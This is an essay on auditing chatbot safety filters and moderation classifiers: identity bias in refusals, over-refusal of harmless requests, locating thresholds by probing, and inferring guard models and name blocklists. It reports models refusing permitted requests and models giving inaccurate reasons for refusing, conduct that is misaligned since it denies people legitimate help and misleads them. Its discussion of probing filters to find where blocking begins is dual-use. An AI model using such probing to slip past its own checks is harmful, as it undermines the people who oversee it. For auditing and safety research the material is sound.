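One of the seven datasets used by Proebsting and colleagues can show whether identity words themselves trigger flags, because it inserts different identity words into the same short phrases. On this set, OpenAI's false alarms almost disappeared for seven of the nine groups, but the false-alarm ratio was 1.83 for straight people and 3.59 for LGBT people. The words themselves must have triggered those flags. These templates isolate the cause, though the plot summaries are closer to what writers produce. Neither kind of data describes ChatGPT as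 a whole. According to Proebsting and colleagues, OpenAI ran its moderation tool on the answers in its web interface, but users there also encountered the model's own refusals, which the audit did not cover.

The mix of prompts affects comparisons between groups as well as overall block rates. If prompts about one group are more often toxic, a filter will block more of them even if the group mentioned has no effect on its decisions. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) corrected for this in a large comparison of models. The remaining gaps reached only 1.16 percent for Llama 3 8B and 2.16 percent for Teuken, a European model.

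*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared four commercial classifiers on demographic parity, which requires a classifier to flag the same share of comments about each group, whether or not the comments are toxic. All four did worst on comments about sexual orientation, and OpenAI's had the largest gaps overall. Google's came closest to parity, but this doesn't show that it worked well, because a classifier that flagged comments at random would also achieve parity. The study included a random classifier as a baseline for this reason.

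Achara and Chhabra tested whether the classifiers gave the same verdict on reworded comments. Translating a comment into German and back rarely changed the verdict, but paraphrasing it with GPT-3.5 often did. OpenAI's classifier flagged only 35 percent of the Reddit comments it had flagged before they were paraphrased. Some of these changes were correct, because the paraphrases had altered the meaning. When Achara and Chhabra checked 100 harmful Reddit comments, they found that paraphrasing had made 16 harmless. Others may have become milder, which should also lower a classifier's score. The classifier is probably oversensitive to wording, but the test can't establish by how much.

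### Therapy conversations and different rulebooks

Two filters can give different results for the same text because they enforce different rules. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 258 counseling transcripts through three moderation systems. OpenAI's flagged 2 percent, Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1 percent, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28 percent.

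Random variation doesn't explain the gap. The researchers ran every transcript through each system five times, and only a few results changed, usually in a secondary category. About 90 percent of Llama Guard's flags fell under its rule against specialized medical, legal or financial advice. Without them, its flag rate would have been around 3 percent. A company that wants its chatbot to avoid medical advice might consider those flags correct, but they would be useless to one building a therapy chatbot.

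Kim and colleagues also compared the flags with human judgments of which therapist responses were harmful or inappropriate. Each system missed most of these responses: OpenAI's caught 9 percent, ShieldGemma 3 percent and Llama Guard 34 percent. Llama Guard also flagged acceptable material almost as often as harmful material. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on harmful and acceptable cases, was 0.51, while guessing would give 0.50. On its own, a low flag rate could be mistaken for evidence that these filters leave therapy alone.

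The transcripts came from human counselors, so the audit doesn't measure how often a filter would interrupt a chatbot acting as a therapist. The human labels were also uncertain, because two annotators agreed reasonably well but far from completely on the transcripts they both labeled (kappa of 0.64).

### What the chatbot knows about the user

A chatbot may also respond differently to the same request depending on who seems to be asking. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a short biography of the user and then made a sensitive request. They sent more than 225,000 requests. The model refused 76 percent of right-leaning political requests from liberal personas and 44 percent from conservative ones. It refused 40 percent of left-leaning requests from liberal personas and 68 percent from conservative ones.

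These gaps apply only to requests that the model refused for at least one of 22 personas but not for all of them. The researchers were right to select these requests if they wanted to know whether identity can change a close decision. But they excluded every request that the model always answered or always refused, so the average gap across all political requests must have been smaller.

The researchers also ran a check that more auditors should copy. Because only five biographies represented each identity, they generated a second set for Black personas and another for White personas, then compared the two sets for each identity. Refusals differed significantly between these sets for requests for dangerous or illegal information, but not for political requests. That makes the political result fairly convincing. But it casts doubt on the finding that the model refused dangerous or illegal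 information more often to women, younger people and Asian Americans, because the details of a few biographies could have produced those differences.

More recent models show similar but smaller effects. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) combined 2,700 user profiles with questions from national election surveys and had models answer on a five-point scale. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5 percent of the time when the user was described as conservative, 16.2 percent when liberal and 11.9 percent when politically neutral. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4 percent of the time overall, and no personal attribute changed its refusal rate by 5 percentage points or more.

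Stating either liberal or conservative views raised Claude's refusal rate, so the pattern isn't simply a bias against conservatives. A model might reasonably decline to rate a policy for someone who has just stated their politics, to avoid flattering them, but that would not explain why Claude declined more often for one side. The refusals were also heavily concentrated on abortion, where the rate was 72 percent, so the result may be weak evidence of how Claude treats conservatives who ask about other subjects.

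Unequal refusals can distort other measurements too. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tried to measure how far the models shifted their opinions toward the user's, but a refusal contains no opinion. On matching questions that Claude answered for both liberal and conservative users, its answers differed by 0.58 points between the two groups. Under the most extreme assumptions about the missing answers, the gap could be anywhere from −0.05 to 1.15. The researchers dropped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from this analysis because it gave a usable rating only 59 percent of the time.

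In small open models, differences in refusal rates between groups can be far larger than the noise. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer a survey about abortion in the role of 627 different women. The model refused for 8 to 10 percent of them in each of three runs. When the researchers counted a persona as refused if any run failed, the rate was 8 percent for White personas and 75 percent for those whose race was given as "Other".

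An apparent bias in a filter can also have another cause. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models to complete 2,219 unfinished sentences based on Wikipedia. Some prompts stated that the user was Black, White or Singaporean, and others suggested an identity through dialect. One model never refused. The other, Gemma 3 12B, was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who said he was Black than one who said he was White. But only 38 of its 1,743 refusals were explicit, and the White profile received the most of these, with 15. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt, which looks more like confusion about the task than a safety decision. Gemma did treat users unequally, but this is weak evidence about safety filters.

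The comparison with dialect also needs care because the dialect prompts contained no biography. Prompts in African American English led to 116 evasions, compared with 95 for standard English prompts without a biography. Prompts with a biography stating that the user was Black led to 630. The biography seems to have mattered much more than the dialect.

### Equal treatment and intention

Equal treatment is sometimes the wrong standard. OpenAI openly applies stricter rules to minors, and countries have different laws about what people may publish. A filter that ignored these differences would be consistent but might break the law. Context can also matter, since the same insult may be an attack in one conversation and a quotation in another.

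Auditors also have to choose which rate should be equal across groups. Demographic parity requires equal block rates, while the measure that Proebsting and colleagues used requires equal false alarm rates. A filter usually can't satisfy both if one group's name appears in far more abusive text than another's. The two standards agree for matched pairs of harmless requests, which is a good reason to prefer such pairs. Auditors should still write down, before testing, which differences the company's policy allows. Otherwise they could easily find a gap and then decide it was unjustified.

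Even a large, repeatable and unjustified difference shows only that a feature affects the outcome, not that anyone intended it to. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that Zulu speakers may get more evasive replies because the models learned from little Zulu text, or because the software splits Zulu words into fragments that resemble forbidden ones. They also raise the possibility of deliberate bias. All of these could produce the same block rates, so more prompts won't settle the question, but training data, instructions to human raters or internal messages might. A company's response can also be informative, because knowingly leaving a gap in place is a choice, whatever caused the gap.

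Li, Chen and Saphra's 2024 study found that GPT-3.5 refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than fans of any other team. The gap with Philadelphia Eagles fans was 5 percentage points for requests for dangerous or illegal information, 7 for right-leaning requests and 10 for left-leaning ones. The model tended to treat fans as more conservative if their team's supporters were more conservative, but Chargers fans were not unusually conservative. The effect was probably unintended and may have come from the team's name, its city or a quirk in the biographies.

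## Locating a filter's threshold

Matched pairs can show that a feature of a request affects its outcome, but not how far a request can go before the filter blocks it. A screenwriter, for example, may want to know how violent a scene can be. Many filters give each text a score and block it if the score reaches a threshold. If a chatbot hides its scores, an auditor cannot determine that threshold by probing, but can find where blocking begins on another scale, such as a ranking of scenes from mild to gruesome.

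### Why probing cannot recover the number

Suppose a filter gives request x a score s(x) and blocks it when

s(x) ≥ t

where t is the threshold. Let h be any strictly increasing function, which means that a higher input always gives a higher output. The filter would block exactly the same requests if it used the rule

h(s(x)) ≥ h(t)

because h keeps all the scores in the same order. If the scores run from 0 to 1 and h squares them, a threshold of 0.6 becomes 0.36. If h cubes them, it becomes 0.216. These three filters agree about every possible request, so an auditor who sees only which requests they block can never tell them apart.

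The blocks don't prove that the filter uses a graded score. A filter that gave 1 to every request it blocks and 0 to everything else would block the same requests with a threshold anywhere between 0 and 1.

Random variation reveals a little more. If the score of a request varies from run to run, the auditor can estimate how often the filter blocks it. Assume that the variation follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, σ, for every request. Then

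p(x) = Φ((s(x) − t) / σ)

where s(x) is now the average score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A request that the filter blocks 84 percent of the time has an average score about one σ above the threshold. But doubling s, t and σ together would leave every p unchanged, so the auditor still can't work out any of the three. Even the distance in units of σ depends on an assumption about the noise that outsiders can't check.

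### Where blocking begins

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot to write scenes at seven grades of screen violence and sends each request 40 times.

| Grade | Scene | Blocked, out of 40 | Block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pie fight | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | A shove in a school corridor | 1 | 2.5% |
| 3 | A bar brawl without injuries | 4 | 10% |
| 4 | A boxing match with a bloody nose | 14 | 35% |
| 5 | A sword fight that ends in a death | 28 | 70% |
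| 6 | A battle with severe wounds | 37 | 92.5% |
| 7 | The same battle in gory close-up | 40 | 100% |

A graph of these rates is called a response curve. The block rate passes 50 percent between grades 4 and 5, and a straight line between those two points puts the halfway point at

4 + (50 − 35) / (70 − 35) ≈ 4.4

Fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to all seven grades gives the same answer, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.25. That margin covers only chance variation between runs of these seven requests. Requests about a different boxing match might give a different result, so a real audit should use many scenes at each grade.

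The auditor's numbering is as arbitrary as the filter's. If the grades were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, the straight-line method would put the halfway point at about 11.4. Under any numbering, the chatbot usually writes the scene with the bloody nose and usually blocks the one with the death, which is more useful for a screenwriter to know than either number.

The gradual rise from 0 to 100 percent has at least two possible explanations. The filter may treat all users alike but have a noisy score, so that anyone who asks for the boxing match has a 35 percent chance of being blocked. Or each user may have a sharp threshold, but at a different grade from other users. Suppose the auditor sent each request once from each of 40 accounts. If blocking began at grade 2 for one account, grade 3 for three, grade 4 for ten, grade 5 for fourteen, grade 6 for nine and grade 7 for three, the totals would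 match the table.

Both explanations are realistic. GPT-4.1 refused one Wikipedia page in 75 of 100 reruns, and OpenAI's stricter rules for minors and risky accounts would give different users different thresholds.

The auditor can separate the two explanations by recording which account sent each request. Two requests for the boxing match from the same account would get different results about 45 percent of the time with one noisy threshold, but never with sharp thresholds. Even if each account goes through the grades only once, about four of the 40 accounts should get a block at grade 4 and an answer at grade 5 under the noisy threshold, while none should under sharp thresholds. The difference matters to users because a person facing a noisy filter can try again.

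The choice of scale matters too. Many classifiers estimate how likely a text is to break a rule, not how severe it is, so a mild but obvious insult can score higher than a veiled threat. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) had experts grade the severity of 988 chatbot replies and found that guard models' estimated probability of "unsafe" was only weakly correlated with severity. A response curve plotted against severity may therefore rise slowly even if the filter has a single sharp threshold on its own score.

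An auditor could use Yin and colleagues' grades as an outside scale. Their severity rules cover 11 topics, with four levels of harm above a safe level. For invasion of privacy, the levels run from discussing the subject to giving actionable instructions. But the step from level 3 to level 4 also changes the victim from an individual to a group. If blocking rose sharply between those levels, the auditor could not tell which of the two changes had caused it.

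Some filters don't reach a 50 percent block rate anywhere on the auditor's scale, so the audit has no halfway point to report. One of the datasets that Shukla and colleagues sent through Twitch's AutoMod has offensiveness ratings from several annotators. AutoMod blocked only 19 percent of the messages at the top of that scale, which every annotator had called hateful.

An outside scale makes it possible to compare companies' filters. Kim and colleagues tried to make moderation systems comparable by giving them one another's category definitions, but classifiers such as OpenAI's still used their own fixed categories. Sending the same graded texts through each system avoids this problem.

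### Television ratings as a scale

The best-known audit of this kind, *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (2024), used the age ratings on American television. Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues collected synopses of 1,392 episodes from the first seasons of 100 popular shows, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from the synopses, and found real scripts for 81 of the shows. They then ran all the scripts through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free tool that scores text for developers.

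The endpoint flagged 69 percent of the real scripts, 18.6 percent of GPT-3.5's and 17.2 percent of GPT-4's. It flagged 50 percent of the real scripts rated TV-PG, the mildest rating in the dataset, and 71 percent of those rated TV-14. OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13, so the endpoint was flagging many stories that broadcasters consider suitable for some of the company's youngest users.

On this scale, the halfway point for real scripts was around TV-PG. For the generated scripts, it was probably above the adult rating, TV-MA, although the filter and the shows were the same. Length may explain much of the gap. Real scripts averaged 11,728 words, about 20 times as many as the generated ones in a pilot test, so they had far more room for a violent scene. Mahomed and colleagues also ran each real script through the endpoint 60 times and each generated script 20 times. If one flag was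 enough to count a script as flagged, as it was in their pilot test, the real scripts had more chances to be flagged.

Age ratings only weakly predicted what the endpoint would flag. Among GPT-3.5's scripts, each step up in age rating was associated with an increase of about 4 percentage points in the chance of a flag, after adjusting for genre. Being a drama or an animation was associated with an increase of about 25 points. Age ratings also cover sex and bad language, so two shows with the same rating may have very different amounts of violence.

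The pattern reversed in one group, where GPT-3.5 worked from the longest synopses and its scripts for shows with higher ratings drew fewer flags. Mahomed and colleagues suspect that the model was not reproducing those shows faithfully. When a filter checks the model's answer, grading the request can mislead an auditor, because the model may have toned down the answer before the filter checked it.

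The flag rates Mahomed and colleagues found don't quite establish their conclusion that ChatGPT would block much of what appears on mainstream television. In late 2023, ChatGPT left some suspect text visible with an orange warning and removed other text under a red notice. The endpoint returned only one kind of flag, so nobody can tell from it how many scripts ChatGPT would have removed.

### When the scores are public

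The same audit found OpenAI's thresholds much more directly. The endpoint returned a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each of 11 categories. Mahomed and colleagues searched 269,578 results for the highest score without a flag and the lowest score with one. The threshold had to lie between them.

| Category | Highest score without a flag | Lowest score with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.619996 | 0.6200015 |
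| Sexual content | 0.529 | 0.531 |
| Harassment | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| Hate | 0.338 | 0.566 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.009 | 0.014 |

The violence threshold was almost certainly 0.62. The range of possible thresholds for hate is much wider because few television scripts scored near the boundary. In every category, all flagged texts scored higher than all unflagged ones, as they would with a fixed threshold. Any overlap would have meant that something besides the score influenced the flag.

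The thresholds differed too much between categories to compare scores directly. A score of 0.02 was enough to flag a text for self-harm instructions, but 0.6 was not enough for violence. Mahomed and colleagues divided each score by its category's threshold, so that 1 marked the threshold in every category. The rescaled scores show which texts exceed the threshold, but a text at 0.9 for hate is not necessarily as close to it as one at 0.9 for violence. Squaring all the rescaled hate scores, for example, would change 0.9 to 0.81 without changing any decision.

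In September 2024, OpenAI introduced a successor to the audited model. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) states that the new model's scores more accurately represent the probability of a violation. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 27, 2025 as the shutdown date for the remaining models in the older family, so nobody outside the company can repeat the audit on the system it tested.

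Comparing thresholds across versions of a filter can be misleading. In a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, a developer reported that the new model had flagged a harmless Portuguese message with a violence score of 0.356. If the report is right and violence triggered the flag, the new threshold for violence was at most 0.356. That is lower than the earlier threshold of 0.62, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had become stricter, because the scores had changed as well.

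When Dai and colleagues ran their Wikipedia texts through the newer model in 2025, it flagged 2.4 percent of them, and 81.5 percent of the flags were still for violence. One flagged text described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Dai and colleagues consider such flags too broad because OpenAI's original description of the system treated neutral accounts of violence as acceptable. However, OpenAI's current guide, *Moderation*, defines the category as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", which arguably includes an account of a fatal accident. The threshold may therefore be working as intended, though most readers would find the definition surprising.

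An auditor with an Azure account could also send the same text at each severity setting of Microsoft's Azure filters and see where blocking begins. This would show where the text falls on Microsoft's own scale.

Neither method works on someone else's finished product. A company can ignore OpenAI's flags and apply its own cutoffs to the scores. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, for example, includes sample code that applies a separate cutoff of 0.5 to the violence score. The developer who complained about the Portuguese message also found that ChatGPT did not flag it. For a chat product that shows neither scores nor settings, auditors have to go back to response curves.

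### One threshold, unequal protection

An auditor can't tell how well a filter works just from knowing its exact threshold. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested this in November 2026 with a decision model called Jev, which scored each prompt from 0 to 1 for harmfulness before a small language model could answer it. They used AdvBench, a collection of plainly harmful requests, and XSTest, which contrasts unsafe requests with safe ones that sound alarming.

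| Prompts | Average score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.765 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520 harmful) | 0.98 | 0.4% answered | about 0.8% answered |
| XSTest (200 unsafe) | 0.87 | 7.5% answered | 14.5% answered |
| XSTest (250 safe) | 0.14 | 10.8% refused | 4.0% refused |

At a threshold of 0.5, an unsafe XSTest prompt was nearly 20 times as likely to get an answer as an AdvBench prompt. Someone who tested the filter only on AdvBench might conclude that it blocks almost all harmful prompts. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because an answer to a harmful request can be harmless. When one of the authors checked 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful requests, six were safe.

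The table also shows that XSTest prompts are much more useful than AdvBench prompts for locating a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.765 let through only about two more of the 520 AdvBench prompts, a change an auditor could easily mistake for chance. Most AdvBench prompts score so high that either threshold blocks them, while more of the XSTest prompts score near the threshold.

Moving the threshold can't fix every error. A question about choking an opponent in judo scored 0.88, while a question that XSTest labels unsafe scored 0.78. Any threshold low enough to block the unsafe question would also block the judo question.

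Cognetti and Krishnamachari also chose a threshold that kept the refusal rate for safe prompts at or below 10 percent on part of their data. On the 100 safe prompts they had held back, the refusal rate was 14 percent. If the true rate were 10 percent, a result at least that high would occur about one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence that the true rate on new prompts is above 10 percent. But it illustrates why a company that knows its filter's threshold may still be unsure how often the filter will block harmless requests.

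*Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested commercial systems, including the older OpenAI family from the television audit. It measured each system's AUC, the probability that a random hateful text scores higher than a random harmless one. OpenAI's AUC was 87 percent on both ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written statements, and HateXplain, a set of short human-written posts. But its false alarm rate was 5.6 percent on ToxiGen and 41.1 percent on HateXplain.

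The scores ranked texts about equally well in both sets, so the gap probably arose because HateXplain posts labeled harmless scored higher overall. Many of these posts contained slurs or the names of minorities, and some weren't clearly harmless. When two of the researchers reviewed a sample of OpenAI's false alarms from both sets, they judged 10 percent to be hateful and were unsure about another 13 percent.

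*Lost in Moderation* suggests that badly placed thresholds may be causing errors, because the systems' AUCs tended to be higher than their accuracy. This is weak evidence. If the scores of hateful and harmless texts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 87 percent would allow at most 79 percent accuracy, even with the best threshold. OpenAI's accuracy on HateXplain was 78 percent. The difference in false alarm rates is a better reason for developers to test a threshold on their own users' posts before relying on it.

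### Whether companies should publish their thresholds

A threshold would be almost useless to the public without the scores it applies to. If OpenAI announced that ChatGPT blocks violence at 0.62, users who can't see the scores wouldn't know which scenes it allows. OpenAI could also change 0.62 to any other number by rescaling the scores, without changing which scenes the filter blocks.

The case for disclosure is much stronger when the scores are already public. In another forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer asked whether a score of 50 percent for sexual content meant pornography or "a woman in a short skirt". A reply urged OpenAI to return its flagging threshold with every result, and OpenAI probably should. Anyone with enough varied text can already find the thresholds as Mahomed and colleagues did, so secrecy hardly slows a determined evader, while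 honest developers have to guess. OpenAI also warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibration as it updates the model. If each result included the threshold, developers could at least see when the cutoff had moved.

Publishing the scores of a chatbot's own filters would be riskier. Someone trying to evade a filter can currently see only whether an attempt was blocked. Scores would also show whether each new attempt had come closer to getting through. They would help auditors for the same reason, but a company can't publish them for auditors alone.

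Companies could instead describe the boundary with examples, though the danger of doing so depends on the subject. Learning that a chatbot will write a duel to the death but not a gory close-up gives someone very little power to do harm. A precise account of which biology questions get through could help someone plan an attack, and it would expose the safety margin that Anthropic deliberately leaves around such requests. Secrecy doesn't stop people from finding a boundary by trial and error, but it makes them send suspicious requests for which they may lose their accounts. That has some value for biological weapons, but for screen violence it mostly inconveniences writers.

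For dangerous subjects, companies could publish a filter's error rates instead of its boundaries. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) partly does this by rating the current moderation model's accuracy in each category, with 0.875 out of 1 for violence and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. But these ratings summarize performance over all possible thresholds, so they don't show how often the flags developers receive are wrong. The false alarm and miss rates at the thresholds in use, measured on a described set of prompts, would be far more useful to the public and would help evaders very little.

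## Inferring a filter's internal structure

Auditors sometimes claim to know what a filter consists of as well as what it blocks. They may report that refusals come from a separate guard model rather than the main model's training, or that a company keeps a secret list of forbidden names. The source of a refusal can affect who gets it. Developers who use the API will probably get the same refusals as people who use the website if the model itself has learned to refuse a topic, but they may not if a separate filter on the website does the blocking.

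Two chatbots can refuse the same questions about picking locks through different mechanisms. One has a guard model that reads each question and displays "I can't help with that" if the risk seems too high. The other has no guard model, but its developer trained the main model to answer the same questions with the same sentence. If both reply equally fast, no set of prompts can reveal which chatbot has the guard model. The two designs are observationally equivalent, meaning that they produce the same outputs with the same probabilities for every possible input.

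The number of internal designs that fit an audit's results can grow quickly with the number of prompts tested. Suppose a product has a guard model and a main model that can both refuse, with the same message, and an auditor has found ten prompts that the product always blocks. For each prompt, the guard model alone might refuse, or the main model alone, or both. That makes 3^10 = 59,049 possible combinations, all consistent with the results.

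Real products usually leave more clues than this, and auditors tend to reason from them as follows:

1. The product's refusals take distinct forms.
2. Distinct forms come from distinct components.
3. The product therefore has a filter separate from the main model.

Anyone can check that refusals take different forms by reading the replies, but the claim that those forms come from separate components is much weaker, because a single model can refuse in many styles and ordinary software can turn one decision into several messages. Separate safeguards can also leave no distinctive form, like the invisible one that Fable 5 originally had for requests about developing advanced AI.

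The argument works best when a reply would be very hard to explain without a separate component.

### Error codes

Dai and colleagues found error codes alongside ordinary refusals in two products. When they asked GPT-5 to repeat Wikipedia pages, it sometimes refused in prose and sometimes returned error 400, with a message that OpenAI had "limited access to this content for safety reasons". OpenAI's API documentation did not mention this error. DeepSeek's API returned the same code with the message "Content Exists Risk", and labeled the request invalid although the researchers had formatted it correctly. GPT-4.1 refused only in prose.

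A language model produces text, so some other software must have sent these errors. That software may have used a guard model's classification, a list of words, or a signal from the main model. For GPT-5, a guard model is the most likely explanation, since OpenAI has documented other checks that work this way. There is less evidence about how DeepSeek's filter works.

DeepSeek's refusals were also consistent. Over several rounds of testing, GPT-4.1 sometimes repeated and sometimes refused 173 of the 3,121 pages. DeepSeek did this with only seven pages in English and three in Chinese. It refused about 84 pages per round in Chinese, so it must have refused nearly all of those pages every time. A word list would produce this pattern, because the same text always gets the same result.

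But a model's trained refusals can be just as consistent. Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the page "History of abortion" 100 more times, and it refused every time, although it showed no sign of having a separate filter. Consistency therefore adds little to the evidence from the error codes.

### Names that ChatGPT would not write

An answer that disappears midway is better evidence. A language model writes its answer piece by piece and cannot delete text that the user has already seen. If that text disappears, other software must have removed it.

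In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT ended the conversation with an error whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza, and concluded that a hard-coded filter was stopping the model's output before it reached the user. A commentary archived by the AI Incident Database compared the filter to a blunt rule from an earlier era of computing, which deletes the answer and prints an error if the name appears.

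Other evidence besides the error message also suggested a separate component. The names triggered the error in any context, whereas a trained refusal would probably have depended on what the user wanted to know. The same names did not trigger the error through OpenAI's API or on its testing site for developers, so the models available there had not learned to avoid them. When ChatGPT began to write "David Mayer" again a few days later, the other names still produced the error, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. Deleting a single entry from a list would have had this effect.

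OpenAI then confirmed part of this. Ars Technica quotes its statement to The Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and kept it out of responses. Mind Matters, quoting TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI attributed the flag to internal privacy tools. So a separate component existed, at least for David Mayer. The statement doesn't establish that the component was a hand-written list, since an automated system could also flag a name by mistake. It also doesn't cover the other five names.

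Outsiders had much less success explaining why ChatGPT blocked these particular people. Ars Technica linked the filter to complaints about false statements. It had first noticed the error in mid-2023 with the name of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation. But a threat or lawsuit was neither necessary nor sufficient for a block. Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation, and Ars Technica found that his name caused no error. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* reported that Zittrain had not threatened to sue or asked for a block, and it accused Ars Technica of presenting speculation as knowledge. Techdirt guessed that the block on Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, was related to his writing about using EU privacy law to make OpenAI delete his data.

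Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in Techdirt's comments that OpenAI knew of his reporting and had not disputed it. That is weak support, because OpenAI had also ignored his request for comment. Techdirt had the stronger argument. The tests were good evidence that ChatGPT treated certain names as forbidden, but six names are far too few to show how a name got onto the list.

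### The chatbot's own explanation

Many users asked ChatGPT what was wrong. Its reply to The Independent listed "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets" as possible causes, along with a problem with its filters. In an exchange reported by NDTV, its reply suggested that the name closely matched a "sensitive or flagged entity" associated with public figures, brands or content policies.

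Privacy did turn out to be involved, but this doesn't mean that ChatGPT had information about the cause. A model normally gets no information about the software that checks its answers. It can still list plausible causes, and a long enough list will often include the right one.

Models' explanations for their refusals are unreliable even when no separate filter seems to be involved. In the first round of tests by Dai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as the reason for 103 of its 166 refusals. It declined to repeat the Wikipedia page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China because of its "extraordinary length and complexity", yet in more than 380 cases it repeated a longer article. GPT models also cited copyright, although Wikipedia's license allows copying. Dai and colleagues sensibly treat such explanations as phrases the models have learned to use when refusing.

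An auditor can test a model's stated reason for a refusal by removing the supposed cause and trying again. Dai and colleagues did this with pages that GPT models had refused as too long, shortening them to about 19,000 characters. Some of the new requests succeeded, so length probably mattered in those cases, although a second attempt can also succeed by chance. Others failed, with the model still giving length as the reason.

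### Speed and length

Response time may be a clue, because the main model doesn't write an answer if a filter stops the request early. In their study of 15 models, Lipphardt and colleagues timed the replies of those they reached online. Replies they classified as moderated took a median of 3.29 seconds and had a median length of 398 characters, compared with 6.00 seconds and 906 characters for other replies. They interpret this as a sign of "early-stage filtering".

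The simpler explanation is that short replies take less time to write. For a model with no filter at all,

reply time = startup time + length / writing speed

With a startup time of 1.2 seconds and a speed of 187 characters per second, a 398-character reply would take about 3.3 seconds and a 906-character reply about 6.0. Two adjustable values can always be chosen to match two points, so this doesn't prove that there was no filter. But both values are realistic, and they explain the result without a filter. If a filter had sent ready-made messages without running the main model, many moderated replies should have arrived almost at once.

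Most of what Lipphardt and colleagues counted as moderation was soft. In one example, Gemini responded to a statement in praise of anorexia by disagreeing and explaining that it is a serious illness. A filter that stops requests early would not produce that reply. Lipphardt and colleagues also acknowledge that refusals and evasions are usually shorter than full answers, which weakens their interpretation.

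Combining reply times from several models creates another problem, because moderated replies can be faster on average even if no model replies faster when it moderates. Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated the most replies and was also fast, with a mean reply time of 4.44 seconds, compared with 24.59 seconds for DeepSeek. If one model always took 4 seconds and moderated 40 percent of its replies, while another always took 25 seconds and moderated 20 percent, and both answered the same number of prompts, the moderated replies would take 11 seconds on average and the others 16.

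Network conditions can also hide the delay that a filter adds. DeepSeek took an average of 49.56 seconds to reply when Lipphardt and colleagues connected through Turkey, about twice its overall average. The slowest guard model cited by Khatri and colleagues added less than 1.5 seconds.

A better test would compare refusals with harmless replies of the same length from the same model, sent over the same connection at about the same time. If the refusals still arrived much sooner, an early filter would be a reasonable explanation. The time until the first word appears would be even more useful, since it doesn't depend on the reply's length. A filter that reads the answer as the model writes it might not affect either measure.

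### Keeping the model the same

An auditor can learn more by comparing two products that use the same model, because any difference should then come from what surrounds the model. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its V3 model, so Lipphardt and colleagues could run it on their own server and also use it through DeepSeek's API.

Their paper contradicts itself about the result. The abstract and conclusion report a relative 15.2 percent more soft moderation when the model ran locally. The detailed results report the opposite, with soft moderation in 26.8 percent of API replies and 23.2 percent of local ones. The detailed results are probably right, because other figures in the paper are consistent with them. On statements about religion in China, for example, the moderation rate was 41.4 percent through the API and about 24 percent locally.

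Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that the online version may have additional safety layers. But if these simply blocked requests or answers, explicit refusals should have been more common through the API than locally, and they were slightly rarer (3.5 percent versus 4 percent). A hidden system prompt or different default settings could more easily explain a rise in evasive replies. DeepSeek might also have been running slightly different weights under the same name.

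The gap on Chinese religion is large enough to make some kind of intervention by DeepSeek plausible. But even if a filter caused the whole gap, the comparison would show only that it acted on between 17 and 41 percent of the statements. The lower figure is the difference between the two rates, and the higher one applies if the filter also caught every statement that the model would have deflected anyway.

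Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Because Anthropic has disclosed this much of the structure, an auditor with access to both could compare them and concentrate on measuring what the safeguards do.

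Even then, the size of the effect needs interpretation. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post about the previous version, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If the safeguards divert whole tasks to a weaker model, then

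score gap = share of tasks diverted × (Mythos's pass rate on those tasks − the weaker model's pass rate on them)

A small gap in pass rates can result from a large number of diversions. If Mythos would pass 80 percent of the diverted tasks and the weaker model 50 percent, a gap of 5.1 points means that the safeguards diverted 17 percent of all tasks. If the weaker model would pass only 20 percent, they diverted 8.5 percent.

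Without such a comparison, users can easily mistake a filter's effects for a worse model. paddo reports that many people thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned from a suspension in July 2026. Within a day, an outside benchmarking company found that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had promised at the June launch to tell users about every such switch, so testers did not have to infer it from answer quality.

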